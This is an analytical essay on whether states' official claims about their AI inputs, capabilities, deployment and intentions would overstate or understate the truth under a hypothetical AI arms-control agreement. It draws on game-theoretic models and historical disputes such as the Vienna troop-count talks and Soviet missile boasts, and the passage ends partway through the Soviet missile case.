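# Looking strong to rivals and weak to inspectors: which way official AI claims err

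## What it means to face rivals and inspectors at once

When a government makes claims about its military and technological strength, rival governments use them to judge how much they would lose in a conflict. Inspectors use them to judge whether the state is complying with an arms limitation agreement, which caps, bans or reduces a military capability, usually with some form of checking. A state with both audiences gains from looking strong to rivals and no stronger than the agreement permits to inspectors, so its official claims about artificial intelligence (AI) could err in either direction.

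Suppose that a state has agreed to cap its training runs, the long computations by which developers produce an AI model from data, and not to build models that can carry out large cyberattacks unaided. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have proposed roughly this kind of agreement, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and dangerous AI research. Checking is a key part of their design because the parties would not trust each other. Every January, the imagined state sends the inspectorate a declaration, a formal statement of its holdings and activities, which lists its data centres, the advanced chips in each, and the largest training run of the year. One January, a neighbour is deciding whether to send its navy into a stretch of sea that both countries claim. Its planners want to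 know whether the state could shut down their ports by cyberattack in reply. The state's defence minister then gives a speech about the nation's progress in AI.

The speech is an attempt at deterrence, which means dissuading an attack or other hostile act by making the attacker expect to lose more than it would gain. But inspectors also listen to speeches, and naval planners may get to read declarations. If the minister boasts of a model that can paralyse any port in the region, the inspectorate will ask how a compliant state came to have one. The neighbour may conclude that its ships can sail safely if the declaration lists only a modest stock of ageing chips. The minister could instead try strategic ambiguity, deliberately leaving others unsure whether the state has the capability. However, inspectors cannot certify compliance based on a hint, and planners may underestimate the capability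 if a hint is all they have.

A claim's direction of error is whether it overstates or understates a capability. A state that owns 100,000 advanced chips and declares 70,000 has understated its stock by 30,000. We can't infer motive from the direction alone, because a clerical mistake and a deliberate lie can produce the same figure.

### Four things a claim can be about

The claim "Our AI is strong" is too vague to classify as an overstatement or an understatement. Official statements about AI concern at least four different things, and a state can overstate some while understating others.

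Inputs are the chips, computing power and other resources used to make and run models. They are physical and countable, at least in principle, and the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists computing power among the most promising things to verify, partly because frontier AI requires it. Demonstrated capability is what a model has done in a test or in use, such as breaking into a practice network. Deployment is where a model is used and with what authority. For example, a military staff may use it to summarise reports, or may let it choose targets. Intention is what the government means to do with any of this. Intention has no natural scale, so overstatement here means presenting the state as readier to use a capability than it is.

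The table fills in the imagined case.

| Object of the claim | The truth | The official claim | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The state has 100,000 advanced chips | The declaration lists 70,000 | Understatement |
| Demonstrated capability | Its best model broke into a practice network in three of ten attempts | The minister announces that the model can defeat any network | Overstatement |
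| Deployment | Two military commands use the model for planning | A spokesman denies any military use | Understatement |
| Intention | The cabinet has ruled out using it first | The president hints at using it early in any war | Overstatement |

One government could make all four of these claims in the same week, so whether it exaggerates depends on the subject. An inspector can also check the claims against each other, for example by asking whether 70,000 chips would have been enough to train the model the minister boasted about.

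Officials already distinguish between a competitor's AI inputs, capability and deployment. In a television interview on 20 November 2026, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said China's own chip industry was "probably many years behind", but he also called Chinese AI models "dangerous" and spoke of their use in cyberattacks (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He thus rated Chinese inputs low and Chinese capability and deployment high. Both judgments may be true, since a country can do a lot with poor chips or with chips it bought earlier. But a listener would be wrong to take either remark as a judgment of Chinese AI as a whole.

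### False statements, omissions, refusals and mistakes

A government can leave its audience with the wrong figure in several ways. The simplest is a false statement, in which an official says something he or she knows to be untrue. In an omission, every sentence may be accurate, but something relevant is missing. Which of the two has occurred depends on what the inspectorate asked for. A government that leaves a small secret data centre off its list has made an omission if the inspectorate asked for "the principal data centres", but a false statement if it asked for all of them.

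A mild recent case of omission concerned diplomatic talks rather than weapons. After Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping held a summit in Beijing in May 2026, China announced a new dialogue on AI as a formal outcome. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* points out that Washington made no parallel statement. Nobody lied, but someone who read only the American announcements would have underestimated what the two governments had discussed.

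When a state refuses to answer a question or admit an inspector, everyone knows that something is missing, but no one can tell from the refusal alone whether the state's claims overstate or understate what it has. A state that is cheating refuses so that inspectors will not find more than it declared, but states have also refused for other reasons. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman found that Britain resisted inspections between the world wars because it feared that they would expose weaknesses in its forces and show that it had less than others supposed. On their account, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after 1991 because it believed that the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow the government.

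Coe and Vaynman describe a transparency-security trade-off, in which inspection open enough to prove compliance may also expose a state to attack. They model it as a bargaining game between a state that might arm and another that watches it. In each period, an investment in arms succeeds with probability λ, and success is visible to all. If the investment fails, the watcher still detects the attempt with probability τ, which is higher when the first state opens itself to monitoring. The chance of detecting cheating within one period is therefore λ + τ(1 − λ). With λ at 0.1, raising τ from 0.2 to 0.7 raises that chance from 0.28 to 0.73. An agreement holds only if the chance of detection, multiplied by what the cheat would lose if the agreement collapsed, is at least as large as the expected gain from arming minus its cost. More openness makes detection likelier, but it may also make the state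 easier to beat in a war, because inspectors can include spies who recruit sources or note targets. If openness weakens the state enough, no level of it satisfies both sides.

In Coe and Vaynman's game, the watcher and the potential attacker are the same player, so whatever the state reveals to prove compliance reaches its rival at once. With a separate inspectorate, the information might reach the rival more slowly or less completely, though a government would be rash to count on that. Coe and Vaynman also assume that monitoring can miss cheating but never makes an innocent state look guilty. The game therefore leaves out the compliant state that boasts and so looks like a violator. The model can explain why a state would keep inspectors out, but not which way its public claims err.

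Honest mistakes are the remaining source of error, and with AI they may be common. Officials who count the chips on their own soil will miss those that their companies rent abroad. Enough chips are involved that in mid-November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese customers, AsiaOne reported. A declaration that left such chips out might reflect deceit, a badly drafted form, or a ministry that did not know about them. Mistakes about capability can also go either way, since a careless test can overstate or understate what a model can do.

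### When a false claim misleads nobody

The error in a claim can differ from the error in a listener's belief. Suppose the state's ministers habitually add a quarter to every figure. The state has 80,000 chips, and the minister announces 100,000. The neighbour's analysts know the habit, so they divide by 1.25 and reach the correct figure despite the false announcement. If a new minister accurately announced 80,000, the analysts would apply the same correction and wrongly conclude that the state had 64,000.

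Discounting official claims by a fixed amount works only if the exaggeration is regular. If ministers inflate their figures by anywhere from zero to 50 percent, analysts who divide by 1.25 will be roughly right on average but wrong about most individual announcements. The two audiences may also correct in opposite directions. Planners who expect bluster mark the figure down, while inspectors who expect concealment mark it up, so they come to different beliefs from the same published number. Besides knowing that official claims overstate, one therefore has to know whether the audience has already allowed for it.

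### AI agreements in December 2026

The capped state remains hypothetical. As of early December 2026, no agreement between states caps AI training or capability, and none sends inspectors to check what a government has declared about its AI.

In 2024 the United States and China agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. During Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, they agreed on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and on a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese state news agency, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, give matching accounts of the dialogue, except that the White House prefers the term "super intelligence". Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence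 Around AI and Stability?*, points out that these arrangements have no enforcement or verification mechanisms and restrain neither side's AI development. She treats them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other, rather than as arms control.

November brought similar promises. Before the leaders met in Shenzhen, Bessent said that the dialogue would share methods for testing models and set up a direct alert channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared testing methods could reduce honest mistakes about capability, but they would not oblige anyone to report a result. After the meeting on 19 November, Trump said that he and Xi favoured "minimum guardrails" for AI and that they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo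 Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent added the next day that both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military action. He also mentioned "other safeguards", but AsiaOne's account includes no reference to inspections. The pledge on human involvement concerns deployment and intention, which are the hardest things to see from outside, since a missile looks the same on arrival whether or not an officer approved the launch.

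The American side of these talks also shows a government speaking differently to different audiences before any limit exists. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, wrote that the September discussions went on while Trump rejected guardrails in public. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump endorsed minimum guardrails and said he would not allow strong regulation to suppress the technology. The two remarks are compatible if the minimum is low enough, but without a definition, neither Beijing nor American companies can tell how low it is.

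The United Nations has a forum for discussing AI governance but no agreed limits on AI. At the forum's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres spoke of what "any future agreement" should be like, according to Zhang's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) describes governments and companies as still divided over the risks, the safeguards and who should set them. On 25 November a UN committee approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, after the United States and the European Union had objected to the text. The draft concerns the UN's role in discussing non-military uses, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft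 after divided vote*, so even unanimous approval would have put no limit on military AI.

Researchers are working on how to check an agreement that does not yet exist. In late November, a group of Chinese and Western specialists examined how to turn broad goals into concrete claims that outsiders can check. They concluded in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) that practical arrangements still need research and testing. The wider setting is not encouraging. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 with no successor. Perry World House, a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, observes in *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) that nuclear-armed states are now putting their effort into deterrence rather than cooperation. It still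 sees more room for agreement where AI and nuclear weapons overlap than in other parts of either field.

There are three views of how a state's official claims about its AI would err if it accepted a limit on it. The first is that the state would understate its AI, because admitting to anything above the cap would bring punishment. The second is that it would overstate its AI, because a state that fears attack needs to look strong. The third is that it would play its AI down to inspectors and up to rivals. No state has yet lived under such a limit, so the evidence for all three views has to come mainly from older weapons, especially the nuclear disputes over Iraq, Iran and North Korea.

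## The case that official claims under a limit understate

A state that exceeded a limit on AI would face punishment, which gives it a reason to report a lower figure. Suppose that the state with the January declarations is allowed to own 80,000 advanced chips but owns 100,000. If it declares them all, it faces sanctions. If it declares 79,000, it is punished only if someone finds the other 21,000. Say that, on a common scale, it would lose 10 from sanctions if it admitted the excess and 30 if inspectors caught it lying. Lying then has a smaller expected loss than confessing as long as the chance of discovery is below one in three.

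Under a limit of 80,000 chips, a state that owns 60,000 can declare its true figure without penalty. If it declared more than 80,000, the other parties would punish it for a violation it had not committed. Penalties therefore make false declarations more likely to be too low than too high, though most declarations might still be accurate. If nine states out of ten comply and report honestly, and the tenth hides 20,000 chips, the average declaration is 2,000 too low. An inspector who added 2,000 to every declaration would make the nine honest figures too high and leave the tenth 18,000 too low.

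Apart from the cap, fear of a preventive attack also gives a state reason to look weak. A rival that sees the state nearing a decisive capability may attack to stop it from gaining that capability. This reason applies to speeches and test results as well as declarations, and to states still well under the cap. A government whose model might be able to disable a neighbour's air defences in a year has reason to report slow progress now.

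### How uncertainty about arming can lead to war

The political scientists Debs and Monteiro explain how two rational governments could end up in a preventive war. If a state could see every attempt by a rival to build a powerful weapon, its threat to attack first would work, because the rival would not waste money on an attempt that it knew would bring an attack. They find that peace always holds in this case, however much the weapon would have shifted the balance of power. War becomes possible when the state might miss an attempt, because the rival cannot credibly promise not to arm in secret.

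Spaniel, another political scientist, sets out the logic as a game in which each side moves without seeing what the other has done. Suppose the watching state would lose 20 points by attacking and 100 from facing an armed rival. It should attack if it thinks there is more than a one in five chance that the rival is arming. The rival would lose 10 points by building the weapon and gain 50 from having it, but only if no attack came. If the rival always armed, the watcher would always attack and arming would be pointless, but if the rival never armed, the watcher would never attack and arming would be safe. The game therefore settles only when both sides are unpredictable, with the rival arming one time in five and the watcher attacking four times in five. Four-fifths of the attacks then hit a state that was not arming. Debs and Monteiro call such wars "mistaken". These numbers are invented,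 and a real government would see something of what its rival was doing, which should make mistakes rarer.

In this game, a state that admitted to arming would be attacked, so governments deny it whether or not they are arming. Rivals therefore learn little from a denial, and when a denial is false, it understates what the state is doing.

A state that can inflict heavy losses on an attacker has less reason to play down its progress. Debs and Monteiro find that war is more likely when information is poor and when the shift in power would be large relative to what the attacker would lose by fighting. They use this to explain why the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 but did not attack North Korea, whose conventional forces could have inflicted such losses.

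Spaniel objects that the watching state could pay its rival not to arm. The payment would have to match the rival's expected gain from arming, minus the cost of building the weapon. Even inspections that miss a lot reduce the payment needed, because they close off the cheapest and most likely places to build and so make arming more expensive. Debs and Monteiro reply that war still requires uncertainty in Spaniel's account, and that in their own account inspections prevent arming by making detection likely. In both accounts, good inspections should leave fewer states with anything to understate.

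### The two conditions an agreement must meet

But states often refuse such inspections. Coe and Vaynman use their bargaining game to work out when the transparency-security trade-off rules out an agreement. In the game, state A watches state B, which might arm. In each period, A can end the game by taking a costly action, such as war, limited strikes, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. Otherwise it offers B a division of whatever they are disputing. B decides whether to open itself to monitoring, and then whether to accept the offer or fight. If B accepts, it can also pay to try to arm, which A may detect. An armed B would do better in a war, so A would have to make it more generous offers.

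Without an agreement, B stays closed and tries to arm, and A either puts up with this or responds with war or an arms race. All of these outcomes waste resources. Under an agreement, B refrains from arming, and A rewards it with part of what the two sides save. If A catches B cheating, the reward stops.

The agreement has to be transparent enough that cheating does not pay. In symbols, the condition is

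δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

where λ and τ are again the chances of success and of detecting a failed attempt, and S is the total saving from the agreement. W is what B could get from a conflict once armed, V is what it gets if A catches and punishes it, k is the cost of an attempt, and δ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts the future.

Suppose the disputed issues are worth 100 to the two sides together. In a war now, A would get 75, B would get 15, and fighting would destroy the other 10. If B were armed, it would get 85, a gain of 70. An attempt at arming costs 1 and succeeds one time in ten, so B's temptation to cheat is 7 minus 1, or 6, if we ignore the discount. The agreement saves the 10 that war would destroy, so A can promise B at most 10 more than B would get from war. The risk of losing that reward offsets the temptation only if at least six in ten attempts are discovered.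 The one in ten that succeeds is discovered because it succeeds, so monitoring must catch about 56 percent of the rest.

Spies and satellites may be able to do this without B's help. Coe and Vaynman call an agreement that relies on spies and satellites a closed deal, and one that needs B's cooperation an open deal. They expect warships to be easier to limit in a closed deal than cyber weapons of similar effect, because warships are large and look nothing like civilian goods. If openness did no military harm, some open deal would always be possible, however great the temptation, because B could keep admitting inspectors until A was satisfied.

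Openness may also help A in a war, so A must prefer keeping the agreement to exploiting what it has learned. In the example, B could expel the inspectors and then try to arm, which would give it a one in ten chance of 85 and a nine in ten chance of 15, minus 1 for the attempt. That option is worth 21 to B, so the agreement can leave A with no more than 79. If inspections that catch 65 percent of failed attempts would raise A's prospects in a war from 75 to 77, they deter cheating and A still prefers to keep the agreement. If the same inspections would raise A's prospects to 85, A would do better to attack, so B keeps the inspectors out. If lighter inspections that keep A's prospects below 79 would then catch only 30 percent of failed attempts, too few to deter cheating, no level of openness works.

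The model gives the understatement view only limited support. If both conditions hold, B complies and has no violation to hide. Otherwise, the two sides make no agreement, so B has no limit to evade. If a state hides a violation for years, then either monitoring was weaker than the other side realised when the state joined the agreement, or the state has since become more tempted to cheat. Coe and Vaynman also assume that once B is armed, it has a strong incentive to reveal its new power to demand better terms. If so, B has a reason to understate only until the weapon is finished.

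### Naval treaties, missiles and hidden weakness

Coe and Vaynman find the pattern they expect in the arms negotiations between the world wars. The Washington and London naval treaties limited large warships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could hardly miss it. The British Admiralty accepted that small excesses in tonnage might escape notice, but thought they would matter little. A navy could thus have understated its tonnage slightly, but not by enough to change the balance of power.

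The powers reached no such agreement on armies or aircraft. Conscription let a country expand its army quickly, and civilian aircraft factories could switch to military production. Inspections might have solved the problem, since both Britain and France thought close Allied supervision of Germany after the First World War had worked. But Britain would not accept similar inspections of its own forces. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and that this was acceptable only while other countries did not know. Ministers also feared that if France learned of the shortages, it would stop believing Britain's promise to help defend it against Germany.

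A foreign government that took this secrecy as a sign of undeclared strength would have overestimated Britain's forces. Coe and Vaynman add in their appendix that, when there is no agreement, B closes itself off to protect its position in a war, not to conceal that it is arming, which A already expects. In Iraq, another of their cases, the secrets included arrangements for Saddam Hussein's personal security.

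A weak state under a cap might even declare more than it has. If it owns 50,000 chips and the cap is 80,000, it can declare 79,000 without admitting to a violation. Penalties discourage claims above the cap, but not exaggeration below it. A state with 100,000 chips might also declare 79,000, so a declaration just under the cap could be too low or too high.

The Cold War evidence is similar. In a 1951 report, the CIA recognised that more thorough inspections would make Soviet concealment harder but would also expose more American secrets. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but the similar SALT I talks succeeded a few years later. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to satellites that let each side count the other's missile silos. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites at any time and place, then realised that it could not accept such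 inspections itself. The 1987 treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles relied on narrower checks, including a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. By then, Soviet leaders had concluded that their generals were resisting inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

The Soviet Union also concealed real violations. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, report that it broke the SALT II agreement by developing a new missile and encrypting test data that it was supposed to share. It also built a radar that a 1972 treaty on missile defence prohibited. This concealment fits the understatement view, but the penalties were milder than that view assumes. Neither agreement collapsed, and the United States opened talks on two further treaties before the violations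 were resolved. If Soviet leaders expected so mild a response, they had less to fear from either admitting violations or being caught.

### The dispute over troop numbers in Vienna

The best-documented quarrel over an official figure began in the talks on reducing forces in Central Europe, which NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact opened in Vienna in October 1973. The West wanted each alliance to come down to about 700,000 ground troops in the region, and the East eventually accepted that ceiling. *Negotiating European Security* (Brady, 1981) explains that the starting figures mattered because they determined how many troops would have to leave. In 1976 the East declared 805,000 ground troops in the area, but Western estimates were more than 150,000 higher. The East would have had to withdraw 105,000 troops by its own count and more than 260,000 by the Western one.

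The East thus had an obvious motive to understate. A low figure also supported its claim that the two alliances were already equal, which would have made it unfair to ask the Pact for larger cuts. When both sides updated their data in 1980, the gap was about the same size. The West asked for figures on individual divisions, and the East said this was a way to extract information about how its forces were organised. Dean, in *Soviets and US -- edging closer to an agreement at Vienna*, treated the data dispute as the main hurdle to a first agreement. He had led the American delegation and was writing in 1986, a decade after the East first gave its figures. The talks ended in 1989 without an agreement.

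However, Brady suggests that the two sides may have been counting different people, so the gap does not prove that the East lied. The West counted everyone in an army uniform, while the East counted everyone doing work normally assigned to ground forces. A uniformed soldier who spent his service on a building site, for instance, might appear in the Western total but not the Eastern one.

Western estimates were also unsteady. In July 1973, three months before the talks opened, two US National Security Council staff members told Henry Kissinger that their data were "turning to jelly". The CIA had just found 70,000, and possibly 120,000, more Soviet ground troops than it had previously counted, according to *MBFR, September 1973–January 1977*, a collection of American diplomatic documents. That correction was nearly as large as the later gap between Western and Eastern figures, so it would be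 a mistake to assume the Western figure was right and attribute the whole gap to Eastern deceit.

Later evidence confirms the motive better than the size of the error. Using Eastern archives, Bluth found that the Pact had tried to preserve its military advantages in the talks while constraining West Germany's forces. But the minutes of a private meeting in July 1988, *Summary of Discussion among Defense Ministers at the Political Consultative Committee Meeting*, suggest that the Pact's claim of equal manpower was not just propaganda. They record the Soviet minister, Dmitrii Yazov, telling his allies that the two alliances had about the same number of personnel and that the Pact had about 30,000 more tanks.

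Yazov's comparison resembles one that the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London published that year. The institute counted 2.34 million troops for NATO and 2.14 million for the Pact, and 22,200 main battle tanks for NATO and 53,000 for the Pact, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NATO Report Cites East Bloc Superiority*. These totals show that an independent Western count could come close to what a Soviet minister was saying in private. They cannot settle the dispute over the missing 150,000, because they cover a much larger force than the one under discussion in Vienna.

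At the same meeting, Yazov argued that the Pact should publish exact figures. If it understated them, he said, Western intelligence would notice and accuse it of lying. If it inflated them to hide shortages, on-site inspectors would expose the deception. He thought the West already knew the Pact's strength to within about 10,000 men and 1,000 tanks. His reasoning suggests that a government may stop lying in either direction once it believes its rivals can count its forces accurately.

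The Warsaw Pact published detailed figures in January 1989 and claimed "rough parity" with NATO, according to the Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Reveals Troop Strength Data*. The newspaper's *U.S. Sees Massaging of Numbers in Warsaw Pact Data* reported that NATO's supreme commander, General John Galvin, rejected that description but said the data would help in the next negotiations. By then the dispute was at least partly about how to weigh tanks against aircraft, which depends on judgment as well as honesty.

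### When a state gains by inflating its starting level

Understating helps a state when the limit is a fixed ceiling, as it was in the Western plan at Vienna. But some agreements require each side to cut a percentage of what it has, which rewards overstating. Suppose a state has 800,000 troops and must cut them by 17 percent, roughly what the East proposed in 1973. If it reports honestly, it must cut 136,000 troops, leaving 664,000. If it claims to have 900,000, it may keep 747,000 and has to cut only 53,000. Under a fixed ceiling of 700,000, the same exaggeration would hurt it, because the other side would expect it to withdraw 200,000 troops rather than 100,000.

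The East did not inflate its total, even though it had proposed percentage cuts. It argued that equal percentages were fair because the two alliances were already equal, and a higher figure would have undermined that argument. Inspectors might also have asked to see the extra troops. A safer way to inflate a starting level is to keep real but unneeded stock. For example, a state facing percentage cuts in its chips could keep obsolete ones and scrap them later to meet its obligations.

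Governments also like to have something to trade. Brady writes that when senators pressed for American troops to leave West Germany, the Nixon administration replied that it could use the troops as bargaining chips to get Soviet forces reduced. Those troops were real, but the same motive could lead a government to exaggerate. In Spaniel's account of payments for restraint, a state gets nothing if arming would be so costly that its threat to arm is not credible. A government that wants concessions therefore has reason to make a weapons programme sound cheap and nearly ready, at least if it does not fear a preventive attack.

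These incentives are strongest before an agreement takes effect, when the parties are still settling what each will give up. Once a fixed cap is in force, a state that exceeds it gains by reporting less than it has. An inspector should therefore suspect that a declaration of 100,000 chips is too high if it will set the baseline for percentage cuts, and that a declaration of 79,000 under a cap of 80,000 is too low if other evidence points to a larger stock.

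## The case that fear of attack makes states overstate

A government has reason to exaggerate its strength if it fears that looking weak may invite invasion by a hostile neighbour more than it fears the sanctions that may follow a failed inspection. The weaker the state is, the more it gains when others believe the exaggeration. Suppose a state would lose 50 points if attacked, and a rival who knew the truth would have a 60 percent chance of attacking. A false reputation for strength that removed the danger would be worth 30 points. A state whose army already kept the risk down to 4 percent would gain only 2 points from the same reputation.

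### How much suspicion is enough

The neighbour deciding whether to send its navy into disputed waters gains G from sailing if the state cannot shut down its ports by cyberattack, and loses L if the state can. If the neighbour thinks the state has this capability with probability p, its expected gain from sailing is (1 − p)G − pL, which is positive only if p is below G/(G + L). If G is 1 and L is 4, that threshold is 0.2. A state without the capability therefore deters its neighbour as long as the neighbour sees more than a one in five chance that the state has it.

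This is deterrence by doubt, in which an attacker holds back because it is unsure whether the target already has the weapon. The state can prevent the attack without convincing its neighbour. Raising the neighbour's suspicion from 0.1 to 0.25 is enough, and raising it further to 0.9 adds nothing unless the state has misjudged what its neighbour stands to gain or lose. A more destructive weapon lowers the threshold. If L were 99, a suspicion of just over 0.01 would be enough. Weakness raises the threshold, so the states that most need doubt have to create more of it. If the state's forces were so poor that the neighbour would gain 2 instead of 1, the threshold would rise from 0.2 to about 0.33.

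A boast may not deter an attack. Suppose a neighbour believes that 10 percent of states in this position have the capability. If all of them boast, a boast leaves the estimate at 10 percent and the neighbour attacks. If all the armed states boasted but only a third of the unarmed ones did, a boast would raise the estimate to 25 percent and prevent an attack. But the neighbour would then attack the states that did not boast, so they would start boasting too, and the estimate would fall back to 10 percent. Such boasts are cheap talk, meaning that any state can make them and no one can check them. A state that wants to exaggerate therefore usually needs either something its rival can see, such as a weapons test or a parade, or a rival that has not thought this through.

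### Why refusing inspection can protect an unarmed state

In *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, the economists Baliga and Sjöström (2008) worked out when an unarmed state can protect itself by leaving a rival unsure whether it is armed, without making any claim. In their model, a big power, A, faces a small power, B, which has no advanced weapons but may try to build them. B may be "normal" or "crazy", the latter meaning only that it values the weapons more and would do A more harm with them, for instance by sharing them with terrorists. B does not know how willing A is to attack. A "dove" would rather not attack even an unarmed B, while a "hawk" would attack even an armed one. An "opportunist" attacks if B is unarmed, but not if B is armed and probably normal.

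A first sends B a message, which costs nothing. B then decides whether to pay for a weapons programme, and only B learns whether the programme has worked. Next, B admits or refuses inspectors, who can always tell whether B has weapons but not whether B is crazy. Finally, A decides whether to attack.

The numbers below are invented but meet the model's conditions. A's net gain from attacking an unarmed B, a, is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 10. One B in ten is crazy. The programme costs B 1.6 and works half the time. Inspections cost B almost nothing.

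| | B is armed | B is unarmed |
|---|---|---|
| A attacks | A gets a − 10; B gets −2 | A gets a; B gets −10 |
| A does not attack | A gets −1 if B is normal, −12 if crazy; B gets 0 if normal, 2 if crazy | Both get 0 |

Suppose first that the two sides expect full disclosure. An armed B admits inspectors to prove its strength, so A takes a refusal to mean that B is unarmed. Arming cuts B's risk of attack from 50 percent to about 10 percent, because hawks attack either way but opportunists attack only if B is unarmed. B therefore always tries to arm.

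Now suppose that B never admits inspectors, whether or not it has weapons, so A has to guess. A normal B would gain 8 from having the weapon if A attacked, so a programme that works half the time is worth 4 multiplied by the probability of attack. If that probability is 40 percent, the programme is worth exactly what it costs. As in Spaniel's game, the outcome is stable only if neither side can predict the other, which here means that A attacks 40 percent of the time and a normal B builds about 52 percent of the time.

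A's side of the calculation resembles the simple threshold, except that A also worries about leaving weapons in B's hands. A attacks only if a is greater than

s[z(c − d₁) + (1 − z)x(c − d₂)]

where s is the chance that a programme works, z the chance that B is crazy, x the chance that a normal B builds, and c the extra cost of attacking an armed B. The losses d₁ and d₂ are what A suffers if it leaves a crazy or a normal B armed. With the numbers above, the threshold is 2. A thinks there is about a 28 percent chance that B is armed, and this is enough to hold back the opportunists with the least to gain.

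An unarmed B that allowed inspections would raise the risk of attack from 40 to 50 percent, so it refuses. An armed B also refuses. If it unexpectedly proved that it had weapons, A could reasonably suspect that it was crazy, since a crazy B has more to gain from being armed and at peace. A would then attack whenever a was above −2, which happens 60 percent of the time, and some doves would be among the attackers. Armed states' refusals protect unarmed states, because otherwise A could infer from any refusal that B was unarmed.

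Doubt thus partly substitutes for weapons. A normal B arms about half the time under ambiguity and always under disclosure. Ambiguity can benefit A too. Inspectors' findings would not change what hawks and doves do, so they only want B to be less likely to arm. Opportunists lose useful information, so they gain only if ambiguity reduces arming enough to make up for it. Baliga and Sjöström find that every type of A benefits when weapons are fairly expensive, but not so expensive that B would stay unarmed even under inspection. If weapons are cheap, B is likely to arm either way, and opportunists would rather know the result.

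In a third outcome of the game, A's message can affect what B does. Some opportunists send a tough message, in effect a demand for inspections, and everyone else sends a conciliatory one. After a tough message, B always tries to arm, because it knows it will have to show its weapons or be taken for unarmed. After a conciliatory message, a normal B tries only about 46 percent of the time, with the numbers above. The tough message has to lead to more arming. If it led to less, hawks and doves would send it too, since less arming is all they want from B, and nobody would send the conciliatory one. Because hawks also send the conciliatory message, B believes it only if hawks are rare enough compared with doves.

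The model only partly supports the overstatement view, because it predicts silence and refusal rather than boasting. B makes no claims in the model, and proving that it has weapons increases the danger. Silence makes an unarmed B look stronger than it is and an armed B look weaker. Since A knows how often states like B arm, its estimate of 28 percent is right on average. An analyst who treated every refusal as a bluff would underestimate the armed states, and one who treated every refusal as a sign of hidden weapons would overestimate the unarmed ones.

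### When suspicion invites an attack

Deterrence by doubt works against an attacker that wants to exploit weakness. *Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2017) studies an attacker that wants to destroy the weapon itself and would regret attacking a state that had none. Suspicion above the threshold then provokes an attack instead of deterring one. In Spaniel's game, for example, the watching state attacks once it sees more than a one in five chance that its rival is arming, so the suspicion of 0.25 that kept the neighbour's navy at home would lead the watching state to attack.

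In a model by Jelnov and colleagues, some leaders would lose so much standing at home by admitting inspectors that they would rather be bombed. An enemy can then attack a state that has built nothing, even after its own spies correctly report this, because the state will not open its facilities. The model also shows that less accurate intelligence makes the enemy more willing to attack, so an unarmed state that obscures its capabilities may raise the risk of the attack it is trying to avoid.

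In *Nuclear Proliferation, Inspections, and Ambiguity* (2012), the political scientist Brett Benson and the economist Quan Wen compared a world with inspections to one without. In their model, a stronger state can attack a weaker one, do nothing, or pay it to disarm. The weaker state is either "motivated", meaning its weapons would be a threat, or "normal". Suppose one weaker state in four is motivated and will arm, and would want too much money to disarm. The stronger state loses 60 points if it leaves a motivated state armed. If it attacks, it loses 40 points when the target is armed and 10 when it is not. When it cannot tell who has armed, it loses an average of 15 points by leaving a target alone and 17.5 by attacking, so it holds back. If inspectors tell it that a motivated state has armed, it will attack, because it would lose 40 points by attacking and 60 by doing nothing.

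Doubt prevents an attack in this example, but Benson and Wen find that such cases are rare. The threat has to be moderate, and the weaker state has to gain more from fighting with the weapon than the weapon cost to build. If the gain is smaller than that cost, the threat to attack any state that inspectors find arming stops both types from trying. Of the six sets of conditions they compare, ambiguity makes war less likely in only one. They also point out that 190 countries had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons accept inspections, and that only India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea remained outside. Most governments evidently saw little value in doubt, though most were not expecting an attack either.

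An Iraqi general, Hamdani, coined the phrase "deterrence by doubt" to describe Saddam Hussein's policy, but whether Saddam followed it is a separate question. In two older cases, governments went beyond silence and overstated their strength.

### Soviet missiles, 1957 to 1961

On 26 August 1957, the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket able to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. By November, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was talking about "production". A year later he announced that production had been "successfully set up". In January 1959 he said that the country had organised "serial production", and in February he said that it had mastered it. The Foreign Broadcast Information Service's *Soviet Propaganda Treatment of the USSR's Strategic Rocket Capability* (1959), an American study of Soviet broadcasts and newspapers,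 traced this escalation word by word. It also noted that official Soviet translators had begun to translate the Russian for "serial" as "volume", which suggests greater output.

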